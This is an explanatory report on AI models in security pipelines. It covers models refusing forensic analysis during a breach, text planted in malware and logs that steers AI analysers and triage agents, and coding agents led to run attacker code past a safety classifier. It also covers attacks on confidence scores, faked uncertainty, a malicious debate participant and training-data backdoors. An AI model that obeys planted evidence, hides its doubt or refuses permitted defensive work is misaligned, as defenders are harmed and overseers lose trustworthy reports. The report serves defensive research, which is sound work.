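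Cisco Talos calls the harm from unwanted refusals a "safety penalty". In its main example, from July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was dealing with a breach when its primary cloud model refused to analyse forensic data. Talos also compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers.

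Others blame pipeline design. A technical report on the Hades packages, quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), says the embedded text works on "weak pipelines" that pass the start of a file to a model without clearly isolating it as untrusted data. The report considers this a practical trick against simple systems that rely on a language model first, but not a magical way past static detection. ESET likewise argues that no language model should have sole authority to declare code safe.

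Cohen's test is the best evidence for critics of guardrails, because the blocked models were already finding the malware and fewer refusals would have preserved those detections. But fewer refusals would not prevent false clean verdicts or help with files that are too long. A pipeline also has to handle crashes and timeouts, so it needs a rule for missing answers even if its model never refuses. Relaxing guardrails is also risky, because a provider can't easily tell a defender who wants malware analysed from an attacker who wants it improved.

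How much the refusals matter probably depends on the task. A company that checks packages before installation can usually hold one for an hour while a person reviews it, so better pipeline design solves most of the problem. A team in the middle of a breach may not have an hour, so Talos's case for adjustable guardrails is much stronger there. Such a team could also keep a second model with different guardrails ready, and test both models on realistic material beforehand.

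### Separating instructions from evidence

The most common advice is to treat everything in the file as evidence and never as an instruction. Cohen recommends placing the file's contents in a clearly marked block and telling the model that the block contains only material for analysis. This may prevent some false clean verdicts, but it is less likely to prevent a refusal, because a guardrail that examines the whole input can react to forbidden material wherever it appears.

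The advice also doesn't cover how far the model should believe the evidence. In *ALIBI*, the successful text offered a false explanation rather than giving orders, so a model could follow its operator's prompt perfectly and still accept it. Choi and colleagues prompted the model to verify such claims, which cut the number of files that passed as harmless by about half, but 15 of the 35 (42.9%) still passed.

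They conclude that analysers need to keep verified facts apart from claims that the attacker controls. A valid digital signature from a company is better evidence than the company's name written inside a program, which is only a claim, because another stage can check the signature without relying on the model's judgement. Signatures can still mislead. Two of the programs that Unit 42 found on customers' computers had signatures that made them look legitimate, and one signature named Dropbox.

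### Using the text as a warning sign

Text written to influence an analyser is itself suspicious. Fetterman argues that it must always be in plain text, so it can always be detected. Talos has built this idea into CAIRN, a research toolkit that looks for AI-related malware without downloading or running the files. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes up to 24 filters that search information such as extracted text, recorded behaviour and antivirus labels. One filter looks for text addressed to AI analysis systems. Detection rules then sort the files by whether they only contain signs of AI, show suspicious combinations of those signs, or match a known family.

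"Always detectable" is a little too strong, because a filter can see anything the model can read but still has to recognise the text as manipulation. That is easy for a comment copied word for word into nine scripts, but it would be much harder for the explanations in *ALIBI*, which contain no instructions and are meant to look like normal product information. The collection of 84 samples has a similar limitation. It was assembled partly by searching for known kinds of text, so it will tend to miss new kinds.

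A filter doesn't have to be perfect to discourage attackers. Suppose a model misses 10% of ordinary malware, and that planted text raises this to 35%. If a filter detects 80% of such text and sends those files to a person, who catches them all, the model sees only the remaining 20%. It misses 35% of those, so 7% of all the files escape, fewer than the 10% that would escape without the text. In this example, planting text stops helping the attacker once the filter detects about 71% of it.

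The filter will also flag some harmless files, because security researchers quote such text in their reports and a detection rule may have to contain examples of it. Sending flagged files for closer examination is therefore safer than blocking them all automatically.

### Checks that don't read the text

Static and behavioural checks can catch the malware whatever the model's output, and a sandbox does not follow instructions in a file's comments. Cohen lists several signs, detectable without AI, that the Hades packages were malicious. One package was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe code and don't need to run anything, but it ran a program when installed.

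Markovic quotes Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, as saying that some of these older layers may be cheaper, easier to set up and more reliable than a complex model.

These layers can still fail on the same files as the model. According to Cadieux, MANTLEMAZE contains text aimed at AI analysts and also tries to disable the security software on the victim's computer. If the model clears the file and the program runs, it may disable the software that should have caught the model's mistake. A single change to a file may also make both the model and the security software fail. In *ALIBI*, a change made to mislead a language model also hid some programs from Windows Defender, a conventional scanner.

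## AI assistants that triage alerts and review code

The text hidden in malware was aimed at a single verdict, but an AI assistant that triages alerts produces a summary, a severity level and a recommendation, which the next model or analyst reads as evidence. A mistake in any of these can affect every later decision about the alert. The same is true of AI tools that review code and write up the flaws they find.

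### From alert to closed case

Suppose a monitoring tool raises an alert because an employee's account logged in from an unfamiliar laptop at 3 a.m. The assistant starts with the alert record, which gives the account, the machine, the time and the rule that triggered the alert. In *CORTEX* (2025), a design with several models, one model first classifies the alert by type, which determines the searches that follow. Other models then query the company's security tools, perhaps for the account's earlier logins and the programs that ran on the laptop. A final model reconciles the results, reaches a verdict and writes a report with suggested next steps.

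*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an AI triage assistant that might recommend a severity level, draft the analyst's notes, rank incidents, suppress duplicates and recommend closing a case. Destructive actions need human approval, but the assistant still influences what people look at.

Each step leaves something behind:

| Step | What the assistant passes on | What the next stage may never see |
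|---|---|---|
| Search | Matching records | Records outside the search terms or time window |
| Summary | A few paragraphs | The raw records, and searches that found nothing |
| Severity | "Low", "medium" or "high" | How close the choice was |
| Closure | A shorter queue | The alert itself |

An analyst who opens an alert can go back to the raw logs. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. Wrongly closing a real alert can therefore let an attack continue, while wrongly escalating a harmless one takes some of an analyst's time.

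### How often assistants are wrong without any interference

Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack. They gave GPT-4.1 1,247 alerts, one at a time, and let it search the surrounding logs. The attack had caused 225 of the alerts. Nothing in the data was meant to mislead the model. They compared five common ways of organising the investigation. The simplest, a single pass with up to three searches, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst, in which the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, missed 70.2% and processed more than six times as much text.

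In two of the methods, the model reviewed its own decision within the same conversation. It corrected 41 wrong decisions but changed 211 correct ones to wrong ones.

All five methods missed the same 26 attack alerts. If their misses had been independent, that number would have been at most nine, so using one model in five ways gave only some of the benefit of five separate detectors. Escalating every alert that at least one method escalated would have caught 88% of the attack alerts, but would also have sent analysts 143 harmless ones.

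Models newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, make similar mistakes. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the network of a very large technology company and had Google's Gemini 4 review the alerts from earlier detection stages. The model removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that those stages had detected. A smaller Gemini model closed every alert for 17. Canale counts lost attacks as well as closed alerts because one attack can set off several alerts, and analysts can still see it unless the model closes them all.

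Cisco Talos's comparison of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings shows how much results can vary. The models examined about 80,000 synthetic log records and rated them on a scale from 0 (real) to 100 (synthetic), so higher scores were better. Talos chose this task because it needs many of the same techniques as an investigation and is easy to score. Each combination ran in four analyst roles, five times.

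GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting had the best median score, 96.25, but took 34 minutes and cost $55 for each set of four roles. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 58.25 at its lowest setting in about three minutes, for 39 cents, and did worse with more reasoning. Scores could vary widely between runs at the same setting, with GPT-5.6 Sol on "high" ranging from 70.25 to 89.50 on identical data. Across all the combinations, the median score for each role was between 31 and 43, so a typical run leaned towards the wrong answer.

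Talos did not include a real dataset for comparison, so a model that called everything synthetic would have scored 100. The results are therefore better evidence of inconsistency than of accuracy. They also show that the role assigned to a model can affect its conclusion. With the same model and data, the "threat hunter" role typically scored five points higher than the "detection engineer" role.

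*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) surveys the mistakes that language models make in code review. Models report flaws in harmless code, and their verdict can change when variables are renamed, even though the program does the same thing. Some of their repairs pass the tests but leave the flaw in place or add a new one. Many of the studies in the survey used older models, so it is a better guide to the types of error than to current error rates.

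The survey also describes the case of cURL, a widely used open-source tool that paid outsiders for reports of security flaws. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports were low-quality AI output and only about 5% were valid. In January 2026, cURL's founder announced the end of the programme, to remove the incentive for poorly supported reports. About three quarters of the reports were therefore invalid but not identified as AI output, so AI was probably not the only problem.

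### Why a fluent summary hides doubt

If an assistant passes on the sentence "This login is consistent with business travel" instead of a score such as 0.55, the next stage gets no measure of how close the decision was. The model may have found a flight booking, or it may have found no evidence of travel and picked a plausible explanation.

In Tsegai and colleagues' study, one method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. But a search can also return nothing because it covered the wrong hour or the wrong machine, and a summary that reports "no related activity" doesn't show how many places the model searched.

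Average accuracy can hide this problem because most alerts are harmless. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attack alerts, so about 18% of those dismissals were wrong.

Clear writing makes uncertainty harder to notice. Ding and colleagues cite research in which readers preferred AI-written explanations for their clarity, even when the explanations were wrong. They also warn that a model can turn a code scanner's weak alerts into reports that look like careful analysis. Clear writing used to be a reasonable sign that someone had investigated a flaw properly, and people who sort vulnerability reports may still treat it as one.

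Asking a model to state its confidence doesn't necessarily help. Canale trained small models for triage, and they gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer because every training example used that number. A safeguard that let a model close alerts only at 0.9 or above therefore never prevented it from closing one. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict and calibrating it on past alerts, but did not test this.

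References to evidence can be incomplete too. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tested how well the evidence cited in models' reports supported their accounts of what an attacker did. Among actions that the logs could support with or without network records, the reports cited enough evidence for only 27.5% when the models had all the logs, and 25.9% when they didn't have the network records. However, only 64.5% of the actions supported with all the logs were still supported without the network records, and the reports now supported some other actions instead. An analyst would therefore have received a substantially different account of the same attack.

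### When attackers write part of the evidence

Attackers write some of the text a triage assistant reads, much as they do when they hide text in malware. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that cloud logs record file names and browser identifiers exactly as the requester supplied them.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which an outsider with no access to the company's systems gets misleading text into material the assistant will read. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident, and no analyst sees it in time. They tested no system and give no success rates. Their main contribution is a standard for deciding whether such an attack has worked. A tester first confirms that the assistant escalates the incident without the misleading text, then adds the text and counts failures over repeated trials. Without that first step, the tester might blame an attacker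 for a mistake the assistant would have made anyway, since assistants can miss 40% of attack alerts even when no one is misleading them.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured the effect of text planted in synthetic logs on GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. Summaries were the easiest output to distort. The most effective kind of planted text distorted 96% of them, and still distorted 38% when the model had to choose from fixed templates. When the model classified entries instead, the same kind of text made it label only 17% of malicious ones benign. The least effective kind distorted no summaries, so the 96% can't be due to ordinary error.

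Pandey and Bhujang counted no undefended summaries in the 96% case that explicitly called the attack benign. The summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed them. Their count of zero may be too low, because the example they print uses the word.

In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for the broader problem of a later component accepting an earlier one's output without checking it. Schwarz ran text-only sessions with three commercial models and a small local one, and sorted the risks into 41 patterns. In some, a model inferred what the user wanted from indirect cues and then acted as if the user had asked for it. Schwarz didn't connect the models to tools or build a security pipeline. The sessions are evidence of how one model treats its own guesses, and extending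 this to how separate stages would treat each other's guesses is an inference.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) show the effect on a later reader more clearly in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*. They tested AI agents that diagnose faults in IT systems and recommend repairs, using replicas of three online services from a standard benchmark. An attacker with access only to the public side of each service planted false information in its logs and other monitoring data. The agent recommended the harmful repair that the attacker wanted in about 90% of 180 trials. These trials counted as successes whether or not anyone carried out the repair.

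The agents often added accurate details to the false diagnosis. One agent looked up the exact version of the server software, which the attacker had not supplied, and included it in its explanation. A reviewer who checked that detail would have found it correct and might have trusted the rest of the report more. Pasquini and colleagues expect similar attacks to work on AI-run security operations centres, but they did not test this. Their agents ran on GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1, which resisted somewhat better.

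"Friendly Fire", published in July 2026 by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, tested two real coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked the agents to check an untrusted software library for security problems, but the agents ran the attacker's code on the user's machine. According to The Hacker News (2026), the tests covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, as well as GPT-5.5. Both products were in a mode where a classifier lets apparently safe commands run without asking the user, so the attack got past both the agent and the classifier that was supposed to catch its mistakes.

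This proof of concept shows that the attack can work, but not how often. An attack on two products can't establish all of the institute's broader claims: that model-level changes cannot fix the flaw, that commonly used safeguards will fail, and that organisations should not use such agents for cyber defence at all. There is better support for its narrower advice that an agent reading untrusted material should not be able to run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, and that its output should not go unchecked into an automated pipeline.

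### What kept errors from spreading

Tsegai and colleagues used their findings to build a system called AIDA. An ordinary program runs the searches and writes the results to a shared record that later stages can add to but not overwrite. The program distinguishes searches that found nothing from searches that failed. One model proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first model's reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or a sufficiently complete search.

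On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The improvement in missed attacks probably comes from how the first model gathers and records evidence, rather than from the extra reviewers. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the first model alone caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same share as the full system. In the main test, the deciding model overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all of them false alarms.

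The test was also easier than it looks, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A fixed rule that escalated only those alerts would have done better than AIDA, catching 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. For the one it missed, the search was too narrow and found only the original alert, and all three models agreed on the wrong verdict. The challenger could not run its own searches. Independent reasoning helps little when every stage relies on the same incomplete evidence, so a second stage that chooses its own searches might have caught this attack.

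Links to raw evidence help a reviewer check the facts, but they don't guarantee a sound conclusion. Canale required models to identify the log events behind each verdict, and no model cited an event that was missing from its evidence. The models still closed every alert for 31–44% of the detected attacks. A reviewer would have to judge whether the cited events justified the verdict, but nobody may review an alert once it is closed.

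Canale lost fewer attacks with a pipeline that left fewer decisions to the model. A fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts directly to analysts. The earlier stages also linked each attack to several accounts and machines, so closing one alert often left another open. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided, and the model dismissed none of the other 25. On three new simulated networks, it dismissed four attacks. The pipeline detected only 17% of attacks whose types its rules had not been tuned for, and better triage cannot recover the rest because they never cause an alert.

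Pasquini and colleagues instead replace any text an outsider could have written in the monitoring data with a neutral label before the agent reads it. This defence stopped every attack in their tests. They also report that the agents worked as well as before, because repairing an IT fault rarely requires text from users. In security work, however, that text is often the evidence. A model can't recognise a malicious web request if a label has replaced it, so a triage assistant would probably lose more from this defence than a repair agent does. Human analysts can still open the original data, but they need a reason to do so.

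## Attacks on confidence scores and on the option to abstain

The usual remedy for hidden errors is to pass a confidence score with each verdict and let a stage abstain when the score is low, but attackers can influence these scores. They can keep a file away from reviewers by raising a detector's confidence in a wrong verdict, or give reviewers more files than they can handle by lowering its confidence in many right verdicts.

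### Comparing a new file with earlier ones

*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) applied conformal evaluation to malware classifiers. Without changing the classifier's verdict, this method tests whether the new file resembles earlier files closely enough to trust that verdict.

The operator sets aside some files with known labels, called calibration files, and chooses a way to score how strange a file is. If the classifier consists of many decision trees, the score could be the share of trees that disagree with the overall verdict. If it draws a boundary between two classes, files close to the boundary could count as stranger. When the classifier labels a new file harmless, the method compares the file's strangeness with that of the harmless calibration files:

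*p* = (number of calibration files at least as strange + 1) / (*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of harmless calibration files. Suppose *n* is 999 and 19 of those files are at least as strange as the new one. Then *p* is 20/1,000, or 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, the system rejects the verdict and sends the file to another stage or a person. If 400 calibration files were at least as strange, *p* would be 0.401 and the verdict would stand.

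A *p* of 0.02 means that only about 2% of comparable files are this strange, not that the verdict has a 2% chance of being right. The added 1 counts the new file, so *p* can never be zero. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) leaves out the added 1, which would give 19/999, or 0.019. The difference has no practical effect here.

Their 2022 security conference paper introduced a faster successor called Transcendent. The original method retrained the classifier once for every training file, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Transcendent's fastest version trains on one part of the data and calibrates on the rest, which took 11.5 hours. Transcendent also uses separate thresholds for malicious and harmless verdicts, and searches for the pair that gives the highest F1 on accepted files while rejecting less than 15% of all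 files.

### What the p-value assumes

The *p*-value comes with a guarantee only if the calibration files and the new file are exchangeable, meaning equally likely to arrive in any order. The new file is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 files, from most ordinary to strangest, so *p* is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time.

Malware changes over the years, so a file from 2018 is not exchangeable with files from 2014. Conformal evaluation uses *p*-values to detect such changes. Low *p*-values should be rare among exchangeable files, so a low value suggests that the new file comes from a changed population and that the classifier may be unreliable on it.

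This works only if the change makes files look stranger by the operator's chosen measure. An attacker can design a file with the detector in mind, and if it closely resembles ordinary harmless files by that measure, it gets both a wrong verdict and a high *p*-value. The guarantee doesn't cover such a file, because it isn't exchangeable with the calibration files either.

### Results on Android apps

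Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent on about 259,000 Android apps. They trained a classifier on apps from 2014 and used it on apps from the following four years. Without rejection, its average F1 was between 0.44 and 0.48. Among accepted verdicts, F1 was between 0.76 and 0.95, depending on the version of Transcendent. When they instead set thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities, F1 was between 0.39 and 0.53.

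For two versions, F1 among the rejected verdicts was zero, which means the classifier had missed all the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that all the rejected verdicts would have been wrong, but F1 does not count harmless apps correctly labeled harmless. Some of the rejected harmless apps may have had correct verdicts, and reviewing them would have been wasted effort.

A more recent test was less encouraging, even without an attacker. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) compared 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score on Android apps from 2022 to 2024. Although the classifiers received 400 new labels a month to stay current, the 400 verdicts that each score ranked as most doubtful contained on average only 17–31% of that month's errors, compared with about 12% for a random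 selection.

The classifier with the best F1 had an error rate of 13.0% on the 1% of verdicts in which it was most confident, higher than its error rate across all verdicts. A pipeline that reviewed only low-confidence verdicts would have missed these errors.

For nine of the 16 combinations, abstaining on doubtful files lowered F1 on the remaining ones, because abstaining based on these scores removed correct detections faster than errors. All four Transcendent combinations improved F1 by 6 to 7 percentage points. However, Herzog and colleagues replaced Transcendent's usual threshold search with one that needs no labels, so they did not test the method exactly as published. Classifiers also declined much less, or not at all, on three older datasets.

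Better calibration would not necessarily help with abstention. If a detector is right on 92% of files and gives every verdict a score of 0.92, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't show which files to review. Abstention requires wrong verdicts to rank near the bottom by score.

### Changing the confidence but not the verdict

Attackers can target that ranking directly. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made tiny changes to images that raised a classifier's confidence in its wrong answers and lowered its confidence in its correct ones, without changing any of the answers.

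They measured the damage by supposing that a user accepts only the most confident verdicts, then averaging the error rate over every possible share of accepted verdicts. For the classifier EfficientNet-B0, this average rose from 6.9% to 30.1% when the attacker could see the classifier's labels but not its internals, and to 55.3% when the attacker had full access. Accuracy stayed at 77.67% throughout.

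The worst possible ranking gives all the errors the highest confidence. For an overall error rate *e*, the average is then about *e* × (1 + ln(1/*e*)), which is 55.8% for EfficientNet-B0. The attack with full access therefore did nearly as much damage as any attack on the ranking could. A user who accepted only the most confident fifth of the verdicts would have received almost only errors.

The attacks also affected models designed to express doubt, such as SelectiveNet, which learns during training when to abstain. In one version of SelectiveNet, the error rate among accepted verdicts rose from 0.67% to 8.29% when the attacker had full access. Combining five models gave some protection, but their average error measure still rose from 6.4% to between 29% and 38%, even when the attacker had no access to their internals.

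These figures probably overstate what a malware author could do to a whole ranking. Galil and El-Yaniv altered every image they could and needed to know the correct labels. Malware authors can alter their own files but not everyone else's, and the altered files still have to run. However, high confidence in the wrong verdict on their own file is enough to keep it from review, so they don't need to ruin the whole ranking. An operator who monitored only accuracy would not notice the change in confidence.

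Language models often state their confidence in words or as a percentage, and attackers can influence these statements too. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested this in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, mainly on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with medical, factual and reasoning questions. Small changes to the questions or instructions reduced average stated confidence by up to 30%. Common defences mostly failed, and some made the problem worse.

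Unlike the image classifiers, the language models often changed their answers as well as their confidence. In the worst case, they changed every originally correct answer. A drop in confidence could therefore sometimes be a useful warning. The attacks were designed only to lower confidence, so they provide more evidence about unnecessary reviews than about confident mistakes. Both main models are several generations old. Obadinma and Zhu found that the operator's instructions were a more effective target than the question, but an attacker who controls only a suspicious file would have no access to those instructions.

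### How many files people can review

If a detector receives 10,000 files a day and abstains on 2%, people have to review 200 files. If it abstains on 10%, they have to review 1,000. At ten minutes per review, that increase raises the number of full-time analysts needed from about four to about 21.

Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, or 0.8% of those 10,000 files. The threshold of 0.05 in the earlier example would reject about 500 files a day if the new files were exchangeable with the calibration files, and more as malware changed. In the Android test, Transcendent rejected about a fifth of the apps, an average of 26 a day. The same share of 10,000 files would be about 2,000.

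The workload is also hard to predict. Herzog and colleagues reset each threshold every month, aiming to send an average of 11.7% of apps to review. The actual averages ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%. At 10,000 files a day, that would mean 890 to 2,360 reviews instead of the planned 1,170.

Reviewers can also fall behind. Suppose a detector sends 1,000 files, ten of them malicious, to a team that can review 200. If the team picks files at random, it will find two of the malicious files on average, and a pipeline that fails open will let the other eight through. Reviewing the most doubtful files first would help only if the ranking were reliable.

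Attackers can cause such an overload deliberately. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies systems that accept a model's verdict only if a separate program, the certifier, proves that small changes to the input would not change the verdict. Without a proof, the system abstains and uses a slower method or a person. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training data could reduce the share of verdicts with a proof by up to 95 percentage points on inputs that contained a hidden trigger. The certifier still worked correctly, but the system had to abstain on most of these inputs. Lorenz and colleagues also adapted existing defences against hidden triggers, but these had little or no effect.

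### A model owner who fakes uncertainty

The company that runs a model can also misuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract regulators' attention, so its model reports low confidence in their cases, and the lender sends them through a difficult review that many will abandon. In a security pipeline, a dishonest supplier might similarly make its scanner report low confidence when it checks a competitor's software.

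An accuracy test would not expose this attack. In one experiment on loan data, the researchers lowered a model's confidence for applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan. These applicants made up about 2% of the data. The model's accuracy was 91.71% before the change and 91.78% after it.

Confidential Guardian, a proposed defence, looks for a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. An auditor chooses a set of reference cases with known answers, groups the model's verdicts into bands by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts. If the model has an average confidence of 0.60 on 100 cases in a band but gets 95 of them right, the gap is 0.35, and the model fails an audit with a tolerance of 0.10.

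Checking each band matters because the affected group may be small. If those 100 cases belong to a reference set of 5,000 and the other bands have no gap, the average gap over all cases is only 0.007. In the loan experiment, the average gap rose from 0.009 to 0.029, while the gap in the affected band was 0.114.

The auditor also needs to know that the scores are genuine, because a dishonest owner could invent well-calibrated ones. But the owner may not want to reveal a valuable model. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The owner commits to a model, which fixes its weights without disclosing them, then proves that this model produced the scores on the reference cases and that the calculation for each band is correct. The auditor learns only whether every band is within the tolerance.

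This proof is practical for small models. For the loan model, each reference case took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes of communication on a laptop. For a larger model that estimated people's ages from photographs, each case was estimated to take 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes. At those rates, 1,000 reference cases would take seven minutes for the loan model and almost four days for the photograph model. Language models are much larger still, so auditing one this way would probably take a great deal of time and communication.

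The reference set must also include enough cases from the affected group. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of those cases. This is a serious limitation for malware, since an auditor can't collect examples of files that nobody has seen yet. The check would also count false confidence as a gap, but only for the kinds of files in the reference set.

A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, because an honest owner's model can also become badly calibrated as its inputs change. A dishonest owner could also pass the audit and then switch to a different model. To rule that out, the owner would need to prove that live verdicts come from the model they committed to.

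### A debate with one malicious participant

A pipeline can also measure uncertainty by how much several models disagree, which is harder for any one model to control. *The Value of Variance* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in debates between language models. The models answered a question separately, discussed it over several rounds and settled it by majority vote. In some tests, one participant was malicious and introduced plausible but incorrect reasoning.

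The system-level measure of uncertainty is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: how widely the final answers are spread, whether anyone disagrees, and what share of the participants could change the result by leaving. If all five participants agree, the measure is 0. If four answer 18 and one answers 20, the three numbers are 0.72, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.57.

When one participant was malicious, wrong results on school mathematics problems still had much higher uncertainty than right ones. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 3.53 for the system-level measure. A value above 0.8 usually counts as large. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen wrong result would have higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one about 99% of the time.

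Recognising doubtful results did not stop the attacks from lowering accuracy. In ordinary debates among five models, accuracy on these problems fell from 68.4% to 54.9% with one compromised participant and to 9.4% with three. Tang and colleagues also found that keeping only the less uncertain half of the answers could raise accuracy under attack to as much as 100% on one set of questions. In a pipeline that handles 10,000 files a day, that policy would leave 5,000 of them for review.

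The malicious participant was trying to spread errors, not to manipulate the uncertainty measure. One dissenter can raise that measure from 0 to 0.57 even when the other four participants are right, so the measure offers little protection against a participant that dissents to trigger unnecessary reviews.

Mathematics problems may be a poor guide to security work. Every participant in the debate had the complete question and could work out the answer independently, and the malicious participant controlled only its own arguments. In malware analysis, the attacker writes part of the evidence that every participant reads. A false explanation like those in *ALIBI* could persuade all of them, and their agreement would look like certainty. In the AIDA alert-triage system, three models agreed on a wrong verdict because all three relied on the same incomplete search.

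Mathematics problems also have many possible wrong answers, so models that make different mistakes usually disagree. With only "malicious" and "harmless" to choose from, two models that are both wrong about the same input must give the same answer.

Errors may also be much rarer in security work, so more of the reviews would be spent on correct verdicts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 daily verdicts are wrong, and uncertainty separates them from the right ones as well as it did in the mathematics test. If the uncertainty scores of each group follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is halfway between the two averages, reviewers would receive about 96 of the wrong verdicts and 384 right ones. That would be an excellent detection rate, but it would require 480 reviews a day, six times the estimated capacity of an average company.

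## When a stage is itself compromised or misaligned

In Tang and colleagues' debates, the researchers chose which participant would mislead the others, but the operator of a working security pipeline isn't told which stage, if any, will do so. An outsider may have altered a model or the software around it, or training may have given a model tendencies that nobody wanted. Researchers have shown repeatedly that outsiders can alter models. The evidence about misaligned models is patchier, and most of it comes from exercises in which the models were attacking systems rather than defending them.

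### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is a flaw that has no visible effect until an input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. Lorenz and colleagues used triggers to make a system abstain, but a backdoor can also change a verdict.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) shows how an attacker can compromise a classifier through its training data. Security companies collect many of their training files from shared feeds that accept submissions from outsiders. The attacker in this study could submit files but could not control how they were labelled. This limit mattered little because the submitted files were harmless and carried a trigger, so correct labels taught the classifier to associate the trigger with harmless files. The classifier then tended to pass malware that carried the same trigger.

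The attacks worked, with varying success, on Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps. In the Windows experiments, poisoning about 1% of the training set (some 6,000 files) could be enough for the attack to work. Accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed, so measuring recall on a normal test set would not have exposed the backdoor. The defences Severi and colleagues tried stopped some of the attacks but were not reliable.

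In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker can poison a language model with far less than 1% of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model received more than 20 times as much training text as the smallest, so it would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents if the attack required a fixed share of the text. For that model, 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text.

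The trigger made the models produce gibberish, which the researchers chose because it is easy to measure. In a security pipeline, gibberish would mean a missing verdict, and an attentive operator would probably notice it. A backdoor that made the model return a plausible verdict of "harmless" would be much worse. The experiment doesn't show whether 250 documents could create one, or whether the number needed stays constant for the far larger models that companies use today.

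### Tampering with the software around a model

An attacker can also compromise a stage without changing a model's weights or training data. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP targeted the open-source projects LiteLLM, a library that passes a program's requests to language models from many providers, and Trivy, which scans for known vulnerabilities. Unit 42, drawing on work by the security company Socket, connects these attacks to a campaign the following month against Checkmarx, which sells tools that scan code for flaws. The attackers distributed malicious versions of Checkmarx's tools through several of the company's channels.

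The malicious versions stole passwords and access keys, then used them to spread. That is different from changing a scanner's findings or a model's answers. But a code scanner has to read a company's code and often runs inside the system that builds its software. Compromising the scanner can therefore do more damage than getting one malicious file past it, because it can give the attacker access to everything the scanner was meant to protect.

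Checks on where software came from did not always help. On 11 May 2026, the same group published 84 malicious package files within six minutes. The files carried valid provenance records, which are signed statements of the system that built a package. The statements were accurate, because the attackers had run their own code inside the genuine build system. A stage that trusted any package with a valid record would have passed all 84, since a record identifies the build system but doesn't show whether it was compromised. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had documented 373 malicious versions of 169 JavaScript packages, including the official library for using Mistral AI's models from TypeScript programs.

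The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 also involved one of the exchange's own AI tools. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the attackers' months of preparation included sham job interviews and hijacking the tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI. It is unclear whether the tool helped judge files or alerts, so the case is better evidence about the danger of trusted internal tools in general than about detection.

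### Faults that several stages inherit

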